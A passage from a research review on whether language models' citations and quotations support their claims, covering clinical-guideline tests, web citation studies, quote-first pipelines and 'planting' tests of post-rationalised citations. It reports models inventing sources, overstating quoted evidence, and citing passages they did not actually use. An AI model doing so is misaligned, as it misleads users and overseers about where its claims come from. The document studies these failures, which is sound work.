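
(The row for missing details adds together two of the study's categories, incomplete author lists and other incomplete details.)

False details disappeared once the agents could search DBLP, even when they typed the records themselves. With web search alone, they had invented page numbers they couldn't find and changed "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad". The invented page numbers suggest that the model was filling gaps in what it had found, which it no longer needed to do once it had a full record. The changed name could equally be a copying error. Having software copy the record solved the separate problem of omissions, since agents that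 typed it out often left out details such as page numbers.

### Answers made entirely of source text

*ACL-Verbatim* also removes the model's own prose. Its developers converted about 114,000 computational linguistics papers to text and divided them into chunks of 500 to 5,000 characters. For each query, the system retrieves relevant chunks, and a small model labels every token in them as evidence or not. Software joins the evidence tokens into spans and returns these as the answer. The small model has 150 million parameters and was trained on examples labelled by a much larger model.

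The developers tested the system on 20 artificial queries with five chunks each. Annotators found relevant text in 47 of the 100 chunks and marked the best spans. Of the words the system returned, 65.4% were in those spans, and it found 45.4% of the words the annotators had marked. These figures give an F1 of 53.6, compared with 48.7 for GLM-5, the best of the large models the developers prompted to do the same task.

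The paper's title calls the system "hallucination-free", which is true in that every word it returns comes from a paper. But about a third of those words were not in the passages the annotators chose, and the system missed more than half of the words in those passages. Some of this mismatch reflects disagreement about which evidence is best. The annotators were the paper's authors, who call the task subjective and had only limited means of measuring their agreement.

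### Do errors shift to real but unsuitable sources?

These safeguards prevent a model from citing a work outside the collection or altering the stored wording of a quotation, but the model still chooses which source to cite. If the safeguards only displace errors, as in the earlier example of 100 citations, the model should choose the wrong source more often.

In the DBLP experiment, the agents with web search found nothing for 30.1% of the descriptions and corrupted the details of another 6.7%. Direct export almost eliminated these errors, but the share of wrong papers fell only slightly, from 18.6% to 15.7%. The developer attributes the remaining wrong papers to descriptions that fitted more than one publication. The hospital guidelines provide weaker evidence of the same pattern. Clinicians on the research team judged 4 of 96 answers irrelevant when the model pointed to lines, and 6 of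 96 when it copied a minimal set of sentences, although the two versions also had different instructions about how much to include.

Neither result covers the case where no suitable source exists. Every description in the DBLP experiment referred to a paper in the database, so an agent that searched well could always find the right one. A report writer often has a claim that nothing in the collection supports, and the pressure to cite something unsuitable should be greatest in that case.

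In the ACL-Verbatim test, annotators found relevant text in only 47 of the 100 chunks, and the models differed widely in how many chunks they selected from. With a prompt that encouraged broad selection, Mistral Small returned text from 65, so at least 18 of those contained nothing relevant. The small trained model returned text from 40. One query asked how many training examples remained after researchers had reduced a hate speech dataset. One of the retrieved chunks described a similar dataset but did not mention any reduction, yet four of the systems extracted passages from it, including some on the dataset's size.

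This shows that models select real but unsuitable text, but it doesn't show that the restriction causes this, because there was no unrestricted version for comparison. To measure how often the restriction replaces invented sources with unsuitable citations, researchers could run the same claims through a system with and without it, after removing the supporting passages for half of the claims. For each claim without a supporting passage, they would record whether the unrestricted system invented a source and whether the restricted one cited an unsuitable passage or left the claim uncited.

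## Why do exact quotations still accompany overstated claims?

An exact quotation can fail to support the claim beside it for two reasons. The quotation may cover only part of the claim, while other passages in the source cover the rest. Or the claim may go further than anything in the source. A string check can't detect either problem. We can use the counts in the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues to separate the two.

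### How the clinical test worked

The study uses four American guidelines, on heart disease prevention, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o mini wrote the 222 questions, three from each of 74 subsections. Of each three, one asks for a fact, one describes a patient, and one asks how to discuss a treatment. For example, one patient question asks how to classify the blood pressure of a 62-year-old man with obesity and diabetes whose reading is 145/90.

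DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the relevant guideline sections once for each question, and all fourteen models received the same sections, so differences between the models can't come from retrieval. The prompt called for an answer of two or three short sentences, with a marker after each claim containing the section's identifier and a short verbatim quotation.

Software then removed the markers and split each answer into sentences, and DeepSeek V4 Flash picked out those that made a checkable clinical claim. Each claim faced three tests:

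1. Does it have a citation?
2. Does at least one of its quotations match the cited section, allowing for formatting and ellipses?
3. Do the matching quotations support every point of the claim?

DeepSeek V4 Flash was also the judge for the third test. Its input was the question, the claim and the quotations, without the rest of the guideline.

| Model | Claims | With a matching quotation | Fully supported by it | Fully supported after a search for unquoted evidence |
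|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 535 | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

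The table shows eight of the fourteen models, including the best and the worst. Three small models had many claims that failed the first or second test. GPT-4.1 mini, for instance, tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, where they counted only towards the last claim. The other eleven models had a matching quotation for over 90% of their claims, but the share of claims with full support still ranged from 33.1% to 78.3%.

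### What happened to Claude Opus 5's claims

Opus 5 wrote 658 claims and cited a source for 645 of them. All 645 passed the second test because each had at least one quotation that matched the guidelines. The judge found that the quotations fully supported 244 claims, partly supported 399 and did not support the other 2. The full support rate was therefore 244/658, or 37.1%.

For each of the 345 claims with partial support and an added detail, Zhang and colleagues then gave DeepSeek V4 Flash all the sections Opus had received and asked it to copy out text that supported the claim. Software confirmed that the copied text was in the guidelines. This search found support for 316 claims, raising the number of supported claims to 560 out of 658, or 85.1%.

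GPT-5.4 started much higher, at 75.6%, and the same search raised it to 92.7%. The search narrowed the gap between the two models from 38.5 percentage points to 7.6. Most of the original gap came from which passages the models quoted, and much less from whether the guidelines supported what they wrote.

| Outcome | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation supports the whole claim | 244 (37.1%) | 405 (75.6%) |
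| Claim adds a detail; search found evidence for it | 316 (48.0%) | 92 (17.2%) |
| Claim adds a detail; search found no evidence | 29 (4.4%) | 6 (1.1%) |
| Claim overstates a point in the quotation | 54 (8.2%) | 24 (4.5%) |
| Quotation supports no part of the claim | 2 (0.3%) | 0 |
| No matching quotation | 13 (2.0%) | 9 (1.7%) |

(Some rows follow by subtraction from the counts that Zhang and colleagues report.)

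The table suggests that Opus's main fault was incomplete quotation, though the 37.1% alone could give the impression that it made up most of what it wrote. It overstated 8.2% of its claims. Another 4.4% contain details that the search couldn't find in the guidelines, and these are the most likely to have come from the model's memory.

The recovered claims still call for some caution. An AI model judged whether the new evidence was sufficient, and Zhang and colleagues report no human check of this step. Opus may also have learned some of the details, such as standard drug doses, in training.

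### Four kinds of shortfall

When a quotation didn't fully support a claim, the judge first checked whether the quotation mentioned the point at all. If it didn't, the judge classified the claim as having an added detail. If it did but the claim went further, the judge chose one of three kinds of overstatement.

| Shortfall | Example of the change | Claude Opus 5 | All fourteen models |
|---|---|---|---|
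| Added detail | The claim gives a dose that the quotation doesn't mention | 347 | 2,725 (86.6%) |
| Greater strength | "May consider" becomes "should" | 40 | 293 (9.3%) |
| Wider scope | Advice for patients with diabetes becomes advice for all patients | 9 | 115 (3.7%) |
| Association turned into cause | "Associated with lower mortality" becomes "reduces mortality" | 5 | 12 (0.4%) |

(The last column adds up the counts for the individual models.)

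Both of the failed claims that Zhang and colleagues print in full add details missing from the accompanying quotations. In one, Opus wrote that a pregnant patient should be advised about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure. The quotation includes the advice, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12 weeks. In the other, GLM-5.2 gave dose ranges for two statins and wrote that they can lower LDL cholesterol by at least 50%. The quotation names both drugs and mentions "high-intensity" reductions, but not the doses or the percentage.

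Neither claim exaggerates its quotation, but a clinician would still have to look up when to start the aspirin and how much of the statin to prescribe.

These categories depend on where the quotation stops. In the earlier example, a study found "lower mortality in patients over 65", and the model might claim lower mortality in adults. If the quotation includes the age limit, the claim counts as wider in scope. If the model cuts the quotation off after "mortality", the quotation mentions no population, so "adults" counts as an added detail. If the claim doesn't mention a population either, the judge would probably find full support, because it doesn't have the words that the model left out. A shorter quotation can therefore hide an overstatement, and some of the claims that passed may have this problem.

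### Long claims and short quotations

The prompt probably contributed to the low scores. It asked for a "SHORT" quotation and an answer of only two or three sentences, which encourages a model to pack several points into one sentence and support only some of them. Opus seems to have done this more than GPT-5.4. Among claims with a matching quotation, 52% of Opus's had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's.

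Quotations were less likely to fully support longer claims. Opus's quotations fully supported 59.3% of its claims under 25 words, but only 28.1% of those with 35 words or more. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 81.0% and 72.1%. Across all lengths, quotations fully supported 38% of Opus's claims and 77% of GPT-5.4's. Length explains only a small part of this gap. If Opus had written the same mix of lengths as GPT-5.4 and kept its own success rate at each length, its overall figure would have been about 45%.

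The amount of quoted text doesn't explain the remaining difference in support. Opus and Gemini 3.8 Flash both quoted about 1.2 characters for every character of their claims, yet Gemini's quotations fully supported its claims almost twice as often. Gemini's passages may have been more relevant, or its sentences may have made fewer separate points.

Zhang and colleagues also ran all fourteen models with one instruction changed. They asked for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes" instead of a short passage. Among claims with a matching quotation, the share that was fully supported rose for every model, by 11.3 percentage points on average, and the quotations were 27% longer. Among all claims, the fully supported share rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Opus and from 75.6% to 88.2% for GPT-5.4.

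These two models wrote slightly more claims than before, so they didn't improve by making fewer claims. GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 13.2% to 8.3% because it provided matching quotations for fewer of its claims. The gains elsewhere could come entirely from longer quotations, so they don't show that the models wrote more careful claims.

### How reliable are these figures?

Two of the paper's authors checked the AI judge by labelling 70 pairs of claims and quotations without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with it on 91.4% and 88.6% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.858 for one and 0.810 for the other.

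In every disagreement, the judge was stricter than the person. Both annotators accepted all 30 of its full-support verdicts, but they also found full support in 4 or 5 of the 30 claims it marked as partly supported. If the same proportion of Opus's partial verdicts were too harsh, its 37.1% would rise to about 46%. This correction is rough because it rests on 30 claims.

Two other AI judges found different rates of full support but a similar gap between Opus and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 mini found full support for 38.9% of Opus's quoted claims and 76.3% of GPT-5.4's, while Grok 4.3 found it for 29.6% and 64.1%. Zhang and colleagues also had the models answer all the questions twice more. Opus scored about 43% in both rounds, and GPT-5.4 scored 81.3% and 78.5%.

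The questions were unusually favourable, because GPT-4o mini had written each one from a guideline section that answered it. Clinicians also ask questions that their guidelines don't answer, and a model may be more likely to answer those without support from the text.

The experiment also doesn't test quote-first generation, because models had to write each claim as a complete sentence before attaching the quotation. Thirteen of the fourteen models could reason before they answered, so they may have picked out passages in advance, but nothing required them to. The results therefore don't show whether choosing the evidence before writing would produce narrower claims.

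### Citations on the open web

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had to find their own sources and were not asked for quotations. Ten models with web search answered 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, which cover subjects from medicine to bicycle repair. The researchers downloaded the cited pages where they could, which left 761,495 citations to assess. GPT-4o mini rated each citation on a five-level scale by comparing the surrounding text with the cited page.

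| Level | Relation between the claim and the cited page | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Supported | The page contains the claim | 61.2% |
| 4. Amplified | The claim is more certain, broader or more specific than the page | 7.1% |
| 3. Contradicted | The page argues the opposite | 1.1% |
| 2. Misattributed | The page has related content, but the claim belongs to a different context | 6.1% |
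| 1. Fabricated | The page doesn't contain the claim | 24.5% |

Seo and colleagues report a failure rate of 30.6%, but this counts only the two lowest levels, so it leaves out claims that exaggerate or even reverse their source. Including those claims raises the rate to 38.8%.

This scale is more lenient than the clinical test because the judge could look for support anywhere on the page and ignore minor additions that didn't change the main claim. Many of Opus's partly supported claims would probably count as supported here. Even so, almost a quarter of the citations pointed to pages that didn't contain the claim. In the clinical test, only 1.7% of claims with a matching quotation got no support from it. Having to find a quotation may have prevented some irrelevant citations, but those models were also given relevant guideline sections, so we can't attribute the difference to the quotations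 alone.

Two models appear in both studies, and their rankings are almost reversed. In the web study, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest failure rate, at 12.3%, and GPT-5 mini had the highest, at 44.9%. In the clinical test, GPT-5 mini came first and Haiku came third from last. Many of Haiku's claims failed there because it misquoted the guidelines or left out citations, which the web study doesn't count as failures. GPT-5 mini may support its claims well when it has suitable text and must quote it, but not when it has to find the text itself.

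The way Seo and colleagues extracted claims may also have favoured Haiku. For OpenAI's models, they took two sentences around each citation marker, which sometimes included a sentence that the citation wasn't meant to support. For Anthropic's and Google's models, they used the text that the provider's software returned with the citation. This difference can't explain all of Haiku's advantage, because Google's models had a failure rate of 31.9% with the same extraction method.

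The judge agreed well with three human annotators on 200 examples, with a kappa of 0.858. The downloaded pages are a bigger concern, because the researchers could retrieve pages for only 63.2% of all citations, and the text they obtained may differ from what the model saw.

A low failure rate per citation can still leave many answers with an error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 13.1% of its citations, but it averaged 12.7 assessable citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one failure. Faithful citations can also point to poor sources. Seo and colleagues rated 30.1% of Haiku's sources as unsuitable for their subject, such as a personal blog on a medical topic. They rated 8.0% of GPT-5's sources as unsuitable, but GPT-5 failed on fidelity 42.3% of the time.

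### Summaries that widen a finding

Models also overstate research when they have only one text to summarise and no citations to add. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts or articles. They looked for three changes:

- A statement about the people studied becomes a general statement about a whole group.
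- A past-tense result becomes a present-tense one, as when coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats becomes coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

One abstract reported that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. It left out the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo, all of which limit the finding.

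Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one of these broad conclusions. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked only for a summary, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries and 89 of Llama 3.3 70B's contained one. The Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts in the overall analysis, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count was 40. Experts' summaries of full medical articles, written for a journal's news service, didn't differ significantly from the originals either. The odds of a broad conclusion (the chance that one appears divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts'.

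These figures measure changes in wording, some of which are harmless. "Coffee does not increase" may be justified if the study was large and well designed, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the evidence warranted each conclusion. The results therefore show a strong tendency to drop limits, but they don't measure how often the claims are false. The models are also much older than those in the clinical test.

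Asking for accuracy made the problem worse. Telling models "do not introduce any inaccuracies" made the odds of a broad conclusion 1.90 times as high as with a simple request (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's count of broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87 out of 100, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it, but they haven't tested this.

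The instruction to support every point worked better in the clinical study, perhaps because it was more specific. A model can follow it by copying more text. "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't specify that leaving out "26 weeks" counts as one. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers build in a more specific instruction, to report results in the past tense, but it wasn't one of the three prompts they tested.

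## Does choosing the evidence before writing make the text more faithful?

Zhang and colleagues tested models that wrote each claim before quoting. A model that has to choose the quotation first might write a claim that stays closer to it.

An invented example shows how this could work. A model writing about the drug from the earlier example could make either of two claims and use either of two quotations. One quotation gives the study's result, an association with lower mortality. The other comes from the study's introduction, where the researchers say they hope the drug will prevent deaths. The table shows how likely the model is to produce each combination of claim and quotation.

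| | Quotes the result | Quotes the introduction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "reduces mortality" | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Writes "is associated with lower mortality" | 35% | 10% | 45% |
| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% |

Suppose the model always takes the most likely option. If it starts with the claim, it writes "reduces mortality" (55%) and then picks the introduction, which fits that claim better. If it starts with the quotation, it picks the result (60%) and then writes "is associated with lower mortality". The underlying probabilities are the same in both cases, and only the order has changed.

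With other numbers, the order could make no difference, or quoting first could give the worse claim. If the model instead chose at random in proportion to these probabilities, each pair of quote and claim would turn up just as often whichever came first. So we need experiments to learn whether quoting first helps.

### How "Attribute First, then Generate" works

The pipeline by Slobodkin and colleagues has three steps. One example in its prompts uses news articles to answer what colour the carpet was at the Oscars and why it wasn't red. Ai2 Scholar QA, a system that writes literature reviews, follows a similar plan to the pipeline.

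1. The model selects evidence. It copies as few spans as it needs to answer the question, about 100 words in total and never more than 200. From one article it takes "reimagine the carpet color" and "so the talent could better transition from daytime arrivals to the evening". From another it takes "The celebrated carpet at the Oscars" and "will be a 'champagne' color this year". Software finds the spans in the articles, marks where each begins and ends, and numbers them.
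2. The model plans the sentences by returning lists of span numbers in order. The four spans above form the first group. Two remarks from an interview, about the daytime heat and the guests' evening dress, form the next.
3. The model writes one sentence per group. Each time, it receives the articles with only that group's spans marked, along with the sentences so far, and must cover "all and only" the marked text. The first sentence combines both articles: the carpet is champagne this year "to better transition from daytime to evening arrivals". Its four spans become its citation.

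Even this example, which is meant to teach the model the task, changes the source's meaning. In the source, guests arrive in the daytime and stay into the evening, but in the sentence they also arrive in the evening. The next sentence begins "This transition was necessary", although its spans only describe the early start as a problem. Selecting the evidence first determined each sentence's topic, but the model still introduced errors when it rephrased the evidence.

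### The results in 2024

Slobodkin and colleagues tested the pipeline on summarising sets of news articles and answering questions from several documents. The prompted versions used Google's Gemini Pro as of December 2023. For the fine-tuned versions, they trained PRIMERA, a model with only 447 million parameters, for each step.

The researchers compared the pipeline with a prompt called ALCE, which has the model cite whole documents as it writes. They also tried adding citations to finished text by generating questions about each sentence and searching the sources for passages that answered them. A program called AutoAIS estimated how many sentences the cited text supported.

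| Method | Summaries: supported | Summaries: tokens cited per sentence | Answers: supported | Answers: tokens cited per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites whole documents while writing | 88.7% | 844 | 49.8% | 2,153 |
| Adds citations after writing | 67.8% | 138 | 50.2% | 149 |
| Spans first, then a separate call for each sentence | 79.5% | 93 | 78.7% | 65 |
| Spans first, then plans and writes in one call | 72.8% | 75 | 89.3% | 48 |
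| Spans first, fine-tuned small model | 64.4% | 33 | 52.7% | 21 |

On question answering, the best version of the pipeline beat ALCE by almost 40 points when a program scored the answers, but by only 7 points when people did (94.4% of sentences supported against 87.6%). The program may have misjudged citations over 2,000 tokens long. ALCE also left 26.9% of its answer sentences uncited. If the raters had counted those as unsupported, ALCE could have scored at most about 73%, so they presumably skipped them or saw a sample with fewer of them.

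On summaries, the raters found more support for ALCE, at 89.3% against 79.9%. ALCE's text wasn't necessarily more faithful, because a whole article is more likely than a short span to contain everything in a sentence. Of the 109 sentences that raters marked as unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence or the one next to it. When Slobodkin and colleagues extended the spans to full sentences, the fine-tuned model's score on summaries rose from 64.4% to 80.1%.

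The clearest benefit was faster checking. People needed 22 seconds instead of 47 to check support in summaries, and 35 instead of 59 in answers. The prompted pipeline did this with little loss of quality. Raters gave its answers 4.5 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.7 for ALCE, and its fluency scores were equal or slightly higher. But the fine-tuned pipeline's answers overlapped less with the reference answers than the same small model's one-step answers did (24.7 against 32.2 on ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences).

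We can't tell from these differences whether the order matters, because such pipelines can change three things at once. They select the evidence before writing the claim, they may withhold the rest of the source during writing, and they write one sentence at a time.

### Writing one sentence at a time

Both prompted versions of the pipeline select spans first, but only one writes each sentence in a separate call, so comparing them gives a rough test of sentence-by-sentence writing. Separate calls raised the AutoAIS score by 6.7 points on summaries but lowered it by 10.6 on answers. The versions also differed in their examples and in how much randomness the model used, so either change in score could have another cause. Still, sentence-by-sentence writing showed no consistent gain that could explain the pipeline's results.

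Slobodkin and colleagues also removed the earlier sentences from the model's input. About 30% of 113 sentences fitted the surrounding text better when the model could see what it had already written. When it couldn't, its summary of two actors' separation gave both names in full in every sentence and mentioned their request for privacy twice. This experiment measured how well the sentences fitted together, not whether the sources supported them.

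### Hiding the text that the model did not select

The prompted writer could still draw on unmarked text, which probably explains why so many unsupported details came from text right next to the selected spans. Slobodkin and colleagues didn't test the same writer with the surrounding text hidden, so we need other experiments to judge the effect of hiding it.

*Attribute or Abstain* (Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych, 2024) compared giving a model a whole document with giving it only ten passages chosen by a retriever, on six tasks that each involve one long document. The model cited passages while it wrote in both conditions. With only the retrieved passages, the average evidence score rose from 52.3 to 56.2 for GPT-3.5 but fell from 60.3 to 57.0 for GPT-4. Response quality dropped slightly for both models. These are single runs, with at most 100 examples per task for GPT-4, so differences of three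 or four points may not mean much.

A stricter version retrieved the evidence first and gave the writer only that evidence, usually two passages. On questions about scientific papers, this raised GPT-4's share of supported answers from 76% to 83% but lowered its correctness score from 68 to 56. The answers stayed closer to the evidence, but the retrieved passages were sometimes the wrong ones.

On summaries of government reports, the same restriction cut support from 62% to 27%. The reference summaries averaged 517 words, far more than a couple of passages can support. The model probably filled the gaps with material it hadn't been given. Restricting what a writer sees helps only if the selection contains enough for the task.

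### Reversing only the order

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of order. The experiment used a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered questions from a set of 125. The usual prompt asked for a short answer and then the triples the model had used, while the reversed prompt asked for the triples first.

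Over 1,500 trials, models invented slightly less evidence when they put it before the answer, but their answers didn't improve. Faithfulness, the share of cited triples that match one in the input, rose by 0.028, or about 3 more matching triples per 100 cited. F1, which measures how much the words of the answer overlap with those of the correct one, fell by 0.021.

Canedo gives no confidence interval for either change. In another of the paper's experiments on the same questions, the 95% interval for a change in F1 was about ±0.025, so the small drop in F1 could easily be due to chance. As in the clinical test, some models may also have reasoned before printing anything, which would weaken any effect of the printed order.

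Canedo also tested versions of the other two changes. On the same questions, a perfect selection, containing only the triples that lead to the answer, gave an F1 of 0.752 and a faithfulness of 0.935, while the usual 50 triples gave 0.730 and 0.954. Neither difference was distinguishable from chance.

In a separate test, the model answered multi-step questions one step at a time, given only the correct triples for each step and the previous answer. F1 was 0.520, compared with 0.578 when it was given everything at once, apparently because the model needed information about how the steps fit together.

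No published experiment appears to have reversed only the order of quotation and claim in long reports. A simple experiment could keep the sources and instructions the same and vary whether the model writes the quotation or the claim first. The judge would need to compare each claim with the full source as well as the quotation. Otherwise, a change in how much the model quotes could look like a change in how faithfully it writes.

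### Why a small effect of order fits with larger gains from pipelines

In Canedo's experiment, both prompts asked for evidence and told the model to use only the facts provided. When Canedo removed all the facts, models with the second instruction scored an F1 of just 0.035, compared with 0.299 for models that could answer from memory. Because both prompts included this strong safeguard, asking for the evidence first could prevent fewer errors. A pipeline can look much better when it is compared with a baseline that lacks such safeguards.

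Asking for citations can also change what a model writes, whether the citations come before or after the statements. In *Cite Before You Speak*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on an Amazon shopping assistant that, despite the paper's title, put its citations after its statements. Adding instructions to cite raised the share of claims supported by the retrieved product information from 83.9% to 95.5%.

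The citations were much less reliable. Only 71% supported their sentence, and 52% of sentences had a citation. The citation prompt seems to have made the assistant more careful about what it claimed, even when it cited the wrong review. On 60 questions for which the system had retrieved nothing relevant, the assistant with this prompt always said that the information was missing.

Refusals can also account for part of a gain in faithfulness. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) describes a system that must produce exact evidence and refuses to answer if repeated attempts fail. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, it refused around 40% of the time. The documents may often have implied the answer without containing a sentence that stated it.

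### Citing during or after writing

More researchers have compared citing while writing with citing afterwards. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) tested four methods of each kind on four datasets, nearly all with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Human reviewers found that the cited evidence supported every claim in 78% of responses when the system cited afterwards, and in 69% when it cited while writing. Citations that were invented or came from outside the collection appeared in 37% of responses when the system cited afterwards, and in 41% when it cited while writing.

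Buchmann and colleagues found the opposite for a large model. GPT-4's average evidence score was 60.3 when it cited while writing and 47.2 when a retriever added the evidence afterwards. But for Longchat, a small model, the scores were 10.5 and 40.5, and Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. Model size may therefore explain much of the disagreement. A small model has difficulty keeping track of passage numbers while writing an answer, so it does better when a separate component finds the evidence. A larger model can do both, and it can identify the passages it used more accurately than a retriever can.

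Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after writing for most high-stakes uses, but the methods they compared differed in much more than when the citations were added. Some of the figures are also hard to interpret. On FEVER, a set of claims to verify, the best method that cited while writing scored 94% for correctness, defined as the F1 of its citations, and 27% for coverage, defined as the share of the correct citations that appeared in the response. Coverage defined this way is almost the same as recall, and F1 can't exceed 43% when recall is 27%, so they presumably calculated coverage in some other way.

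Retrieval made a larger difference than timing. On the same dataset, it raised the correctness of citations made during writing from 27% to 77%. That fits the earlier evidence that models invent sources mainly when they don't have suitable ones. None of these comparisons shows what happens when a model must copy out its evidence before writing a claim.

### From triples to prose

A triple loses very little when paraphrased, because it usually contains no hedge and no surrounding sentence qualifies it. Canedo's measure of faithfulness is also closer to a measure of verbatim compliance than of support. It can't detect claims that go beyond their evidence, which made up most of the failures in the clinical test. We can therefore learn something about invented evidence from the gain of 0.028, but little about overstatement.

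The effect on prose could be larger. A model that has just copied "in patients over 65" may be more likely to keep the age limit in the claim it writes next. A report also contains many claims, so selecting the evidence first could stop a model from starting a paragraph on something its sources don't cover. But the Oscars example shows that a sentence can drift from its spans even when the model only has to combine them.

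## Does a correct citation show that the model used the source?

Suppose someone asks a system for the capital of Germany, and the system retrieves two passages, "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and "Berlin has the best night-life". It answers "Berlin" and cites the first passage. Wallat and colleagues use this example to point out that two processes could produce the same output. The model may have taken the answer from the passage. Or it may have generated the answer from its training, then cited a passage because it mentions Berlin, and that passage happened to be the one that states the answer.

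The citation is correct in both cases. In the second, though, it is post-rationalised and therefore not faithful, because the passage did not influence the sentence. If the model had cited the passage about night-life instead, a reader could at least have spotted the error.

Whether a model used the source it cites matters mainly when the source differs from the model's memory. Suppose a new guideline lowers the recommended dose of a drug from 20 mg to 10 mg. A model that relies on memory may write 20 mg and cite the new guideline. While the old guideline was in force, relying on memory produced correct citations, so comparing the model's claims with its sources would not have revealed the problem.

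One way to test whether a passage influenced a claim is to alter the passage and see whether the claim changes. Wallat and colleagues propose a second test, which is to add irrelevant documents. If the answer stays the same, a faithful citation should stay where it was. Researchers have run experiments using both tests.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues tested whether irrelevant text can attract a citation. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations, and 1,444 questions that real users had asked and Wikipedia could answer. The test has four steps:

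1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages. Asked about the biggest penguin, for instance, it names the emperor penguin and cites a passage.
2. The researchers copy a short cited statement from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of a document that the model did not cite for it.
3. They put this document in the input and ask the question again.
4. They check whether the model now cites the document with the planted words.

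| Where the researchers planted the statement | Cases | Share in which the model cited that document |
|---|---|---|
| A random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The 12% is 116 citations in 936 cases. Wallat and colleagues apparently counted only the cases in which the old statement reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time.

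An unrelated article that ends with the words "Emperor penguin" is not evidence about the size of penguins. A model that cites it as evidence seems to be matching words instead of checking for support. This doesn't prove that the model answered from memory, because the passage that originally supported the answer could still be in the input. The model may have taken the answer from that passage and then cited the wrong document.

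These citations could have other innocent explanations. The planted words are in the document, so a model told to cite where it finds its answer may just be following instructions. The model may also cite a document again because it had already cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge, too, that the extra text could change how the model arrives at its answer. The most effective bait worked 57% of the time. Their abstract reports this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but it isn't a measure of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

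### Repeating the test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with about 500 questions from each of four collections. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the input.

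They also added a control, in which the model receives the same input without the planted words. The effect of planting is then

P(cites the document | words planted) − P(cites the document | words not planted).

The control rate must be zero for a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, because removing the planted words restores the original input exactly and Khan and Bhuyan had set the model to give the same output for the same input. The control therefore left the main result unchanged. On Natural Questions, the collection Wallat and colleagues had used, the citation moved to the planted passage for 52 of 371 claims (14.0%).

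The control also made almost no difference for passages from unrelated questions. Without planted words, the models cited such a passage in 17 of 7,625 cases.

The way citations are counted made a large difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. On Natural Questions, the model cited 58 of 69 such passages (84%) somewhere in its new answer, but only 9 (13%) for the planted claim. The 84% is misleading because the researchers had chosen passages that the model already cited, and in the control it cited all 69. The 55% that Wallat and colleagues report for this condition may likewise include documents that Command R+ kept citing for the original reason.

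So the control doesn't explain why the rate for relevant but uncited passages fell from 57% to 14%. The citation format may explain some of it. Command R+ can cite several documents for one statement, so it can add the planted document and keep the original. Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the planted passage had to replace the real source to be cited. The studies also differed in the model, the length of the planted text and the scoring. Their rates for random documents are much closer, at 12% and 10.8% on Natural Questions.

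Khan and Bhuyan accept that the model may have cited the planted passage because it was told to answer from the passages, and they didn't check by hand how often this happened. Their own example is hard to judge because "Heath Ledger plays the", in a passage about the Joker, comes close to stating the answer.

### Search agents trained to answer correctly

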